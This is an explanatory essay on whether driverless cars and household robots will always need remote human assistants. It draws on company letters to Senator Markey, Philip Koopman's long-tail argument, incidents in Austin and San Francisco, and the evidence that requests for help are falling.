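# Whether rare situations make remote human assistance for robots permanent

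## What remote assistants do, and what "permanent" can mean

Driverless taxis, self-driving trucks, delivery robots and household robots work with nobody beside them, or are meant to. The companies that run them have people elsewhere who help when a machine meets something it cannot handle. The car industry usually calls this help remote assistance, and the person who gives it is a remote assistant, whatever their job title (the robotaxi company Zoox uses "TeleGuidance tactician"). People who study these machines disagree about whether the job will last. Some think new situations will keep arising on streets and in homes, so somebody will always have to stand by. Others expect calls for help to become so rare that their cost stops mattering.

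Much of the public detail about the job comes from letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company and a sister company of Google, rejected a similar comparison with flight dispatchers. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, wrote in the company's letter that a flight dispatcher follows a plane for its whole journey, whereas a Waymo assistant usually deals with a car for a few seconds and then waits for a request from another one.

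### One request from start to finish

Motional, a robotaxi company with its assistance centre in Las Vegas, gave Markey an example. A car enters a pick-up area and meets unusual traffic controls. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver, registers the uncertainty, stops the car and sends the centre a request with a description of the situation and a plan. An assistant looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked stretch. The software checks the surroundings again just before the car moves off. If it detects something in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the assistant suggested.

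Waymo's procedure is much the same. Its system matches each request with an available assistant certified for that type of request. According to McNamara's letter, the signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way to the American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, and the whole exchange averages "a matter of seconds", so most of the wait is the time the person takes to look and answer. Meanwhile, the car's software keeps driving and keeps trying to resolve the problem. McNamara also points to a 2024 video in which an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the assistant proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

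Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a person answers. The request rate (per mile driven, per hour or per task) therefore overstates how often a human answer changes what the car does. The size of the overstatement is unknown because Waymo withheld the figures as trade secrets.

### Advice, driving and monitoring

SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated-driving terms, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle, in response to some event, so that it can continue its trip. It defines remote driving, also called teleoperation, as a distant person steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions and proposes a sharper test. Driving software senses what is around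 the vehicle, plans a manoeuvre and a path, and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The test does not depend on what equipment the person uses. Someone could turn a steering wheel to show that they would drive over a dark patch on the road, and this would still be assistance if the car used the gesture only as information that the patch is a shadow.

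Monitoring means watching a vehicle's data without influencing its motion. A remote driver has to monitor constantly. An assistant mostly does not have to, but Shi and colleagues make an exception for when the assistant permits the car to enter an area where its software had detected an object. The car may then disregard the detection, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable, so somebody should monitor it until it has left the area. All seven companies assured Markey, in some form, that their software will refuse dangerous advice. This exception weakens that assurance, because an answer such as "that is not an obstacle" changes the information that the safety check uses.

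Waymo and Tesla give their remote staff very different powers. Waymo's assistants cannot drive a car, though Waymo has built a tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can use it to prompt the car forward, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

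Tesla's assistants can give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) has a separate term, remote intervention, for commands that override a vehicle without driving it, and a reboot is probably one of these. If all of those measures fail, a Tesla assistant may take direct control, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla explained in a March 2026 letter that this is faster than leaving the car in a bad spot until a police officer or a Tesla employee arrives.

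Tesla does use remote driving. In May 2026, a remote operator recovering a car from a dead-end street in Houston drove it into a hidden tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The article also lists two earlier collisions, at 8 and 9 mph. Crash filings include only the rescues that ended in a crash, so these three cases don't show how often remote driving goes well.

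### The range of tasks

Some of a Waymo assistant's tasks are simple, such as looking at a picture of the cabin to confirm that it is empty or clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle is harder. The hardest tasks go to Waymo's Event Response Team, which consists of its most experienced assistants, all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

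Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years, has drawn up a less comfortable list. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, includes:

- reading a traffic light or sign that appears in an unusual form
- interpreting the hand signals of someone directing traffic
- finding a way through a work zone that has just sprung up
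- judging whether a shape is a person or an optical effect
- deciding when a car may enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction
- deciding whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian

He argues that these are life-and-death decisions which the industry has labelled as advice, and that the test should be whether a wrong answer can hurt someone. It is hard to dispute that the last items on his list are life-and-death decisions, but a dirty back seat plainly is not. This range matters for any forecast, because a company could automate every cabin check, report a much lower request rate, and still need a skilled person for the crash scene.

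### Novel situations and the long tail

A novel situation is one that the robot's training and testing covered too little or not at all. The industry calls this an "edge case". Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes one from California, where a highway patrol car sometimes slows a whole freeway by switching on its lights and weaving across all the lanes. Human drivers who have never seen this tend to fall in behind, but a Waymo car tried to drive past.

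Situations that are novel for a robot can be ordinary for people. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road safety regulator, wrote in July 2026 that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, made a similar point about big public events in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), saying that some situations the companies call edge cases are ordinary for everybody else on the road.

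The car at the rolling roadblock also illustrates Koopman's point in the same article that driverless cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble and so send no request. Counting requests is therefore not a way to count novel situations, because many requests, such as the one about the dirty seat, concern nothing novel, and some novel situations produce no request.

The long tail is a very large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 such kinds and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles. It then meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace it would meet any particular kind, such as a man lighting a firework in front of the car, about twice a year, which leaves engineers little to learn from.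 It would meet some situation from the tail about 400 times a week. Much of the dispute is about whether the real tail looks like this and whether it shrinks as engineers work through it.

### Why a stopped car still needs someone

When a vehicle cannot continue and no remote assistant responds, its software is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state such as being parked at the roadside. For instance, an Aurora truck is designed to pull safely off the freeway if its request goes unanswered. Companies rely heavily on this fallback when they argue that remote assistance does not affect safety.

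A stationary car can still do harm, depending on where it stops. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped sideways across a street in Austin in March 2026, partway through a U-turn, while an ambulance behind it was trying to reach a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then climbed in and drove it into a garage. Waymo said the incident lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

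San Francisco had a much larger case on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told the city's supervisors that a surge in requests had slowed its responses. In a demand surge like this, many robots need help at once because of a shared cause. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he blamed the company for lacking the capacity to help so many cars at once.

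Even a manoeuvre meant to bring a vehicle to safety can cause harm. In San Francisco, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving company, struck a pedestrian, misclassified the type of crash, and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. Koopman notes that it had alerted its operations centre but did not wait for a reply.

### Four meanings of "permanent"

Someone who calls remote assistance permanent may be making any of four claims:

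- PRESENCE: someone is always on call.
- HEADCOUNT: the total number of remote staff does not fall.
- COST: help remains a material share of the cost of each mile.
- DEPENDENCE: safety or service fails without people.

One of these can hold without another. Suppose a fleet grows tenfold while its requests per mile fall to a fifth. If each car covers the same distance as before and each answer takes as long, the company gets twice as many requests and needs roughly twice the staff, but spends a fifth as much on help per mile. HEADCOUNT holds, and COST may well not. The usual measure of staffing is vehicles per assistant, the size of the fleet divided by the number of assistants on duty at one time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants for February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. A higher ratio means cheaper help per car, but it does not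 show whether the total staff is growing or what would happen if no assistants were available.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, accepted PRESENCE and denied COST. Asked in 2022 whether Cruise could ever remove its remote staff, he replied "Why?" and said customers would have peace of mind knowing a human was there to help, according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. A year later, Gizmodo quoted him as writing that Cruise's cars had remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and that this was already so low that reducing it further would save little.

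Robotaxis can depend on remote assistants for safety or for service, and the companies' letters treat the two differently. Zoox says in its letter that its cars can drive and pull over without a connection to an assistant, which amounts to denying that they depend on one for safety. It also says it will take robotaxis out of service, among other measures, if its assistants become too busy, which comes close to admitting that the service depends on them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, goes further and treats stopping as proof of reliance, because a car that stops when it loses its assistant was evidently relying on one. That seems right for service, but it holds for safety only where the car cannot find a harmless place to stop, as in Austin and in the San Francisco blackout.

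In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) accepts both PRESENCE and the safety half of DEPENDENCE. He writes that the industry seems to expect its remote assistants to "evaporate any month now" and keeps being wrong, and that the real question is whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. In his earlier essay, he predicts that competition will push companies towards the cheapest remote labour the law allows, in which case COST could shrink to almost nothing while people on the road still depended on the assistants' answers.

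## The view that people will always be needed

Koopman has made the fullest case for permanent human help, which began as an argument about testing. In June 2018 he presented a position paper on what he called the heavy tail ceiling. He criticized a method he nicknamed drive/fail/fix, in which a company puts cars on the road, waits for something to go wrong, repairs the software and repeats the process. He wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, this method might never make autonomous vehicles (AVs) acceptably safe. At the time, he proposed a better car that could cope with novelty and detect unexpected events. In his 2026 essays he gives much of that work to remote assistants.

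### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Koopman illustrated the idea with numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk to a NASA workshop that October. He imagined a company whose cars meet one unsafe surprise per million miles, and asked how much a billion miles of testing would help. The answer depends on whether there are a few kinds of surprise or very many.

| | Short list | Long list |
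|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unsafe surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Either way, the cars meet about 1,000 surprises during the test. With the long list, nearly all of these are different, so engineers fix about 1,000 kinds, leaving 99,000 and making the cars about 1% better. At Waymo's early-2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, driving a billion miles would take nearly five years.

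This result assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each also removed 99 related kinds, 1,000 repairs could clear the whole list. Koopman wrote in 2018 that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation would help. An online essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, gives a reason to expect little carry-over: the world varies in so many ways at once that rare problems tend to differ in kind, and patching one leaves the others unchanged. A commenter objected, correctly, that real tails end somewhere, since even an insurance company has a largest possible payout, but this doesn't help much here because Koopman's list of 100,000 is also finite.

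Simulation doesn't easily get around the ceiling either. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that software which passes a set of simulated tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. They suggest that a company could instead watch its fleet aggressively and respond to each near miss before a similar situation causes a loss. The company might then argue that the remaining risk is low enough, provided it also deals with situations that affect many cars at once.

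Koopman did not settle the empirical question of whether real surprises resemble the long list. The title of his 2018 slide on the heavy tail ends in a question mark, and in 2026 he still wrote that the distribution "might be" too heavy-tailed to master.

### The argument in 2026

Koopman's later case, mostly in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds several reasons to the arithmetic. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

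1. For practical purposes, there is no limit to the kinds of situation a car can meet.
2. Ordinary things can combine in ways that change what the car should do.
3. The world keeps changing.
4. Retraining the software on a known problem does not always fix it.
5. A larger fleet meets more of the tail.
6. Therefore, for the foreseeable future, people must supply the judgement that the software lacks.

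Some of the edge cases that Koopman describes are mundane. A car trained on dry and wet roads might misjudge a damp one. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Other cases are much odder, such as the stop signs he has seen at naval air stations, which tell drivers to yield to crossing fighter jets.

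He also writes that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has, by definition, met an edge case. This definition makes the first premise easy to accept, because the premise then means little more than that driving software will never be perfect. Koopman says the question is whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch them all.

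An endless supply of rare surprises supports PRESENCE because it is a good reason to keep someone on call, but it doesn't imply a large bill. At one unsafe surprise per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet four a week, which a small office could handle. COST depends on how often cars request help of any kind, not on how many different surprises are possible.

### Two stop signs

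Koopman's best example of the second premise combines a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any training set. In one scene, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign around to show "slow".

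The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues can help, but Koopman points out how each might fail. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility vest, but may not be. The construction site may be around a corner. A detailed map would show where the permanent signs are, but maps contain errors and some cars may not have one. At school crossings, a guard's paddle means stop only when it is raised, not when it hangs loosely at the guard's side. Koopman also asks how a car would interpret a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

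The number of possible combinations grows quickly. For example, 1,000 familiar objects and features can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most of these groups need no special response, and software that could infer why a worker is holding a sign would not need examples of every version. The premise therefore applies most strongly to software that learns each case separately, and people disagree about how far current systems do this.

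Combinations matter for safety because each part looks familiar, so the software may not treat the situation as unusual. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which a robotaxi was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, which the robotaxi then hit. This premise supports the safety half of DEPENDENCE more than any other premise does, at least for cars that can detect when they are confused and ask for help.

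People can misread context too. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, rightly uses the case to show that assistants have a safety role, but it also shows human judgement failing on just the kind of stop-sign question that he wants people to answer.

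### Change, failed repairs and growth

Koopman mentions the third premise only briefly, but it comes closest to justifying the word "always", because engineers could never finish working through a list that keeps growing, as they in principle could with a fixed list of any length. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) independently support this idea. They argue that machine learning largely neglects "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can quantify, and that its standard mathematical frameworks leave out a future that differs in kind from the past. But they call this a blind spot and want researchers to work on it. If that work succeeded, the world could keep changing while cars needed less help with the changes. Change by itself supports PRESENCE, but it bears on COST only if new situations arrive faster than the software can adapt.

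Koopman's argument about retraining relies on reports of a failed attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which developers train one system to turn sensor data into driving decisions. He thinks such a system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but that it may be hard to work out which new data would remove an unwanted behaviour. He admits that the cause is not yet settled. Failed repairs leave known problems unresolved and so keep COST up for now. They are weak evidence for any permanent claim, because better training methods could remove the difficulty.

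Fleet growth affects the number of staff. The safety engineer Matthew Squair (2018) wrote on a mailing list, in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, that very rare events start to become visible if a company puts ten times as many cars on the road. Unless the cars improve in the meantime, encounters with these events grow in proportion to the miles driven, which supports HEADCOUNT but not COST.

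Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in a strange event, whereas human drivers react in many different ways. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman gives the example of a fleet in which 98% of cars cope with a mass power cut. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, 20 would still be in trouble, possibly while ambulances were trying to get through. This is an argument for DEPENDENCE during emergencies, even if the fleet needs very little help on an ordinary day.

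### How human drivers handle novelty

The conclusion also depends on people being good at handling novel situations, or at least better than the software. Human drivers encounter things they have never seen before, and many crash. Koopman and Widen list robotaxi failures such as hitting a fire truck and getting stuck in wet concrete, but acknowledge that human drivers make all the same types of mistake.

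Koopman replies that people can often tell that something is wrong before they know what it is. They slow down, which reduces the danger and gives them time to think. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and might have driven between them. But something felt odd, so he slowed, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had kept going, he would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner. He told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations.

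Koopman's story is a single example, from a safety specialist who was paying attention that day. He gives no figures for how often ordinary drivers get this right. A comparison of crash rates in unusual situations would be much better evidence.

Koopman noticed the dog from the driver's seat, but a remote assistant would normally have seen it only after the car asked for help, so the car would have had to notice it first. His reply is therefore a better argument for a human driver than for a remote assistant. His own first condition for useful help is that the car must know when to ask, and he says this problem is far from solved. If engineers did solve it, a car could slow down when a scene looked odd, as he hoped in 2018, and part of the human advantage would disappear.

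### How long "foreseeable" lasts

Koopman is more cautious when he gives dates than when he speaks generally. He writes that edge cases are "here to stay", and in his 2026 slides he says the same of remote assistants. But he also writes that covering enough edge cases to live with the rest is "easily a decade away", "If it can be done at all." In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025, updated early 2026), he says that companies will not remove people completely this decade and probably not in the next. That prediction extends to about 2040, with an exception for some major innovation in autonomous driving.

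So his position is weaker than "never", and much of it rests on a prediction about machine learning. He expects foundation models (large general-purpose models trained on broad data) to handle more rare situations, but not enough to make cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon. He thinks training data produced by generative AI will probably help with some unusual combinations but still fall short. Anyone who expects these methods to generalise better can accept his 2018 arithmetic and still reject his forecast.

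Koopman also thinks the industry has already "admitted defeat" on edge cases by hiring remote assistants. That seems premature. The hiring is good evidence that companies need assistants now, but a company that planned to stop using them in five years would also have to hire them.

Koopman describes the real race as reducing human attention enough for the business to be profitable, without causing a catastrophe along the way. He sees nothing inherently wrong with people continuing to help. He also expects the service to depend on them after safety has improved, because a car that avoids anything dangerous will sometimes get stuck mid-journey.

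### Cummings and Brooks

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars" because remote operators supervise all of them. She puts less weight on strange situations than on the unpredictability of neural networks, which can answer the same question differently when someone asks it twice. Her example is a language model, but language models vary largely because they choose words partly at random, which driving software need not do. She does not say when this supervision might end. She also warned in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) that communication delays or a stressed operator could cause deaths.

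Rodney Brooks built humanoid robots at MIT, has founded several robot companies, and has graded his own technology predictions every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make a profit. This claim is about cost, which Koopman's tail argument does not settle. Brooks says people believe the cars get human help every few miles, but he cites no source.

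In November 2025 a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside Brooks's house, on a steep and narrow San Francisco street, when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked toward the car three times to force it back. Eventually it turned, paused and drove off uphill, and he inferred that a remote person had told it where to go. He says any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around. If he is right about the remote person, the help came only after the car had made three dangerous attempts to pass.

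Brooks's record is a reason to be somewhat cautious about sceptics' dates. In 2018 he predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that looked and felt like one in San Francisco, though it had people in the loop and was less flexible than a human driver. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from summer 2026, he agrees to count services with remote operators towards another of his predictions, as a "watered down" version of what he had meant.

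He also counts people whom the argument from rare situations leaves out. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs that a remote adviser can't do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A food delivery robot, he says, needs at least three people per delivery: one to load it, the customer to empty it, and a remote operator who can take over. He reports that humanoid robot companies' current plans for customers' homes all involve a remote operator. Koopman extends his argument to robots in general because, he argues, nobody can train them on enough edge cases for the real world.

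Brooks's own company, Robust AI, is an exception. It has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and Brooks says it has no remote operations for any of them. Anyone working nearby can grab a robot by its body or handlebar and redirect it.

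## The view that the need for help shrinks to a negligible cost

Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether robotaxis make money. Waymo says its rate is falling. In his February 2026 letter to Markey, McNamara wrote that requests do not grow "in a 1-1 ratio" with miles driven, because better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile. He expects the improvement to continue and says staffing will change accordingly. He also argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software resolves most requests before a person answers.

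These claims are vague. If Waymo's mileage rose tenfold and its requests ninefold, requests would not have grown one for one with miles, but the company would still need far more assistants. "Materially reduced" suggests a bigger drop, but McNamara gives no figure. Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles need help, according to Markey's report, quoted in the Miami Herald (2026). Waymo also stands to gain if regulators and investors believe its cars need little help.

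McNamara says that a car may send a request as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo could therefore lower its request rate by having its cars skip some of these requests. This would save money without making the cars any better at handling strange situations.

Motional gave Markey the only figures that show a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual static obstacles. After its engineers improved the cars' lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share fell to about 6%. Obstacle requests almost certainly became much rarer, because otherwise the total number of requests would have had to rise fifteenfold. But the total may not have fallen. If the cars sent 100 requests over some distance in 2022, about ten were about other things. If those ten stayed constant, the total over the same distance would now be about 11, but if they rose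 to 94, it would still be 100.

Motional's experience partly answers Koopman, whose arithmetic assumed that each fix removes one kind of surprise. A car that gets better at changing lanes can get around a parked lorry, a fallen branch or a dumped sofa. But obstacles caused 90% of requests, so they were not rare, and Motional's experience is better evidence about common requests than about rare ones.

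### How a request becomes a software fix

A remote assistant's answer can be useful after the car has driven off, because the company has a record of the scene, the car's request for help and the path the person approved. Motional's letter describes these human-reviewed paths as potential training data, intended to reduce the need for help across the fleet. Aurora also reviews recordings of its assistance sessions to improve its product.

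Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a broader process, which starts from poor driving of any kind, whether or not the car asked for help:

1. A program called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better versions of what the car did.
3. It trains the driving software on these versions.
4. The new software drives in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix.
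5. Waymo releases the software if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Engineers can use simulation to test a fix on many variations of a single event, changing the weather, the road layout or the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends simulations in which the other traffic reacts, because recorded traffic would carry on as before even if the car now braked or swerved. Waymo also uses software to label and sort its driving data, which should help engineers find similar cases. It collects complaints from riders and local people too, which may reveal mistakes that neither the car nor the Critic detected.

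Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, tries to find failures before its trucks meet them on the road. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a tool that feeds realistic errors into the driving software during simulations and searches for combinations that end in a collision. Within minutes it found that the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that a truck would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to meet this problem once. Finding it in simulation saves a small fleet a lot of driving, but Waymo's fleet was driving a total of about 24,000 miles every hour in early 2026. A fleet of that size would meet a problem this common several times a day, so the example is weak evidence about events that are a thousand times rarer.

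The process also depends on the quality of the human answers. When the assistant in Michigan wrongly told a car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, the exchange produced a record of the scene and an answer, just as a correct reply would have. Unless a reviewer caught the error, software trained on that record would learn to drive past school buses. Koopman's account of Waymo's school bus trouble also suggests that retraining can fail even when engineers know exactly what to fix.

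### Situations that no fleet has recorded

Most kinds of surprise on Koopman's long list would never appear in a company's records, so engineers could not fix them one at a time. The optimists' best reply is that a situation can be new to a driving fleet without being new to a model trained on much broader data.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, so software that looks only for free space might drive past. Few driving records include burning vehicles, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of fires. Waymo has trained part of its driving model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to draw on this knowledge. That part can signal that the scene is dangerous, and the car can then turn around or take another route. The driving software can already turn around, so it needs only the warning. The same reasoning applies to Koopman's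 two stop signs, if the model has learned what road workers do.

Waymo says these hints help with situations "far outside its standard training data". It also says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and judge space poorly, so a faster system does the driving. The slowness may matter less for the questions that cars now send to people, because those can usually wait a few seconds.

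Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how broad training might help. Developers often train driving software to imitate recorded drivers. Nvidia's researchers argue that this works badly in rare, dangerous situations, because there are few examples to copy and the software does not learn why the driver acted. They started with a model that Nvidia had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, to give it some physical common sense. They then trained it to write a short explanation linking something in the scene to a decision, and to plan about six seconds of driving that fits the explanation. A final round of training rewarded good explanations and plans that were consistent with them.

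Nvidia compared this model with one that produced only the planned path. The new model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are useful gains, but it would take six successive cuts of 35% to bring a failure rate below a tenth of its original level. Nvidia also sells technology to companies that build self-driving cars, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

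*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports one such test, in which six driving models were run on a set of unusual scenes without extra training. A later version of Nvidia's model, Alpamayo 1.5, did best, with an average path error about a third as large as that of the two standard models. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, had the largest average error of all six. Most of the models' average scores for manoeuvres fell in a range that the researchers associate with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed, and they describe generalisation to these scenes as "still limited". Broad training therefore seems to help, but in early 2026 it was still far from making rare situations routine.

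A general model may also confidently misread a scene. Thirumalai, who wrote Waymo's August 2026 post, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate", and that a car cannot refresh the page and try again. He was criticising competitors who rely on a single AI system. Waymo uses a separate layer of software to check each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check should catch a path that leads into a wall, but it is less clear that it would catch a lawful, physically possible path based on a misunderstanding of what a road worker wants.

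Broad data can also give robots practice with rare situations. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator can generate camera and laser-sensor data for scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can create a scene by describing it in words or by converting ordinary dashcam footage.

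Driving software trained in an unrealistic simulation could learn the wrong behavior, though. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026) that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on them. She said Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% on the company's own test, which compares how a vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Such a test needs a real drive for comparison, so it can't directly check a scene that no car has driven through.

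Waymo says in its August 2026 post that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and that driving without a person on board reveals new situations that simulation and supervised driving can miss. Koopman could agree with both statements, but he and Waymo disagree about how often a car will need a person's help in these situations.

### Whether help disappears, becomes cheap or stays by choice

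Optimists make three different predictions. Some expect human help to disappear, which would make all four claims of permanence false. Others accept PRESENCE but deny COST, because they think a small staff will be able to look after an enormous fleet. An optimist could also accept PRESENCE but deny DEPENDENCE, arguing that companies will keep people on call because customers like it.

Hardly anyone in the car industry defends the prediction that help will disappear. None of the seven companies that wrote to Markey promised to remove its assistants, and Waymo plans to keep a mix of local and overseas staff as it expands. Tesla comes closest, writing that its software is designed to drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote assistance. But the same letter says remote assistants "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety" and that Tesla will keep building up its remote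 operations as it grows. If assistants are critical to safety, the cars do not yet meet the design goal.

Brett Adcock, the founder of the humanoid robotics company Figure, supports the prediction more firmly. He wants robots that can work for days in unfamiliar homes. *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an admiring account by Peter Diamandis in Metatrends, describes this goal as autonomy with "no human in the loop" and no remote operator. According to the Free Press Journal, Figure's robots already do useful work in commercial settings without a network connection, which would rule out remote help while they work.

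Diamandis reports that Figure's robots made one error in 67 hours of continuous work. At that rate, 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would make about 12,000 errors a day. Some would be harmless, and the robots might correct others themselves, but a company with that many robots in homes would probably want staff available to help. Figure's goal for 2026, useful work in an unfamiliar home with "minimal human intervention", was more modest than Adcock's long-term aim. The company planned to use its home trials to measure how often someone had to step in.

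1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, shows a similar gap between ambition and product. In January 2026 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO could turn any prompt into new actions "even without prior examples", according to AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*. In August, 1X still offered customers scheduled sessions with a remote expert for tasks NEO could not do alone, and OODA Loop noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

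The prediction that help will remain but become cheap has much better support. The newsletter Understanding AI, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, called 70 assistants a "surprisingly small number" for Waymo's fleet and said this had big implications for the company's commercial viability. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so its assistants were on duty for a little under two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, while a taxi driver is there for the whole ride. This doesn't prove that the cost is negligible, and it leaves out the people who retrieve stuck cars, but it shows that remote help can be a small part of the labour even before the cars can handle rare situations on their own.

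Vogt gave the best-known defence of keeping people by choice. When asked in 2022 about removing remote staff, he answered, "Why?" and added, "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that," according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. He also said that Cruise's cars relied on people less than 1% of the time, but a year later he put the figure at 2–4%. He may have been measuring something different, but the two figures don't show a decline. Cruise has since shut down, according to Fortune, so its fleet can't produce more data to resolve the question.

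A company that says it keeps assistants only to reassure customers could test this claim by running some cars without them and publishing the effects on safety and service. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the company keeps assistants because the cars need them or only because customers like having them.

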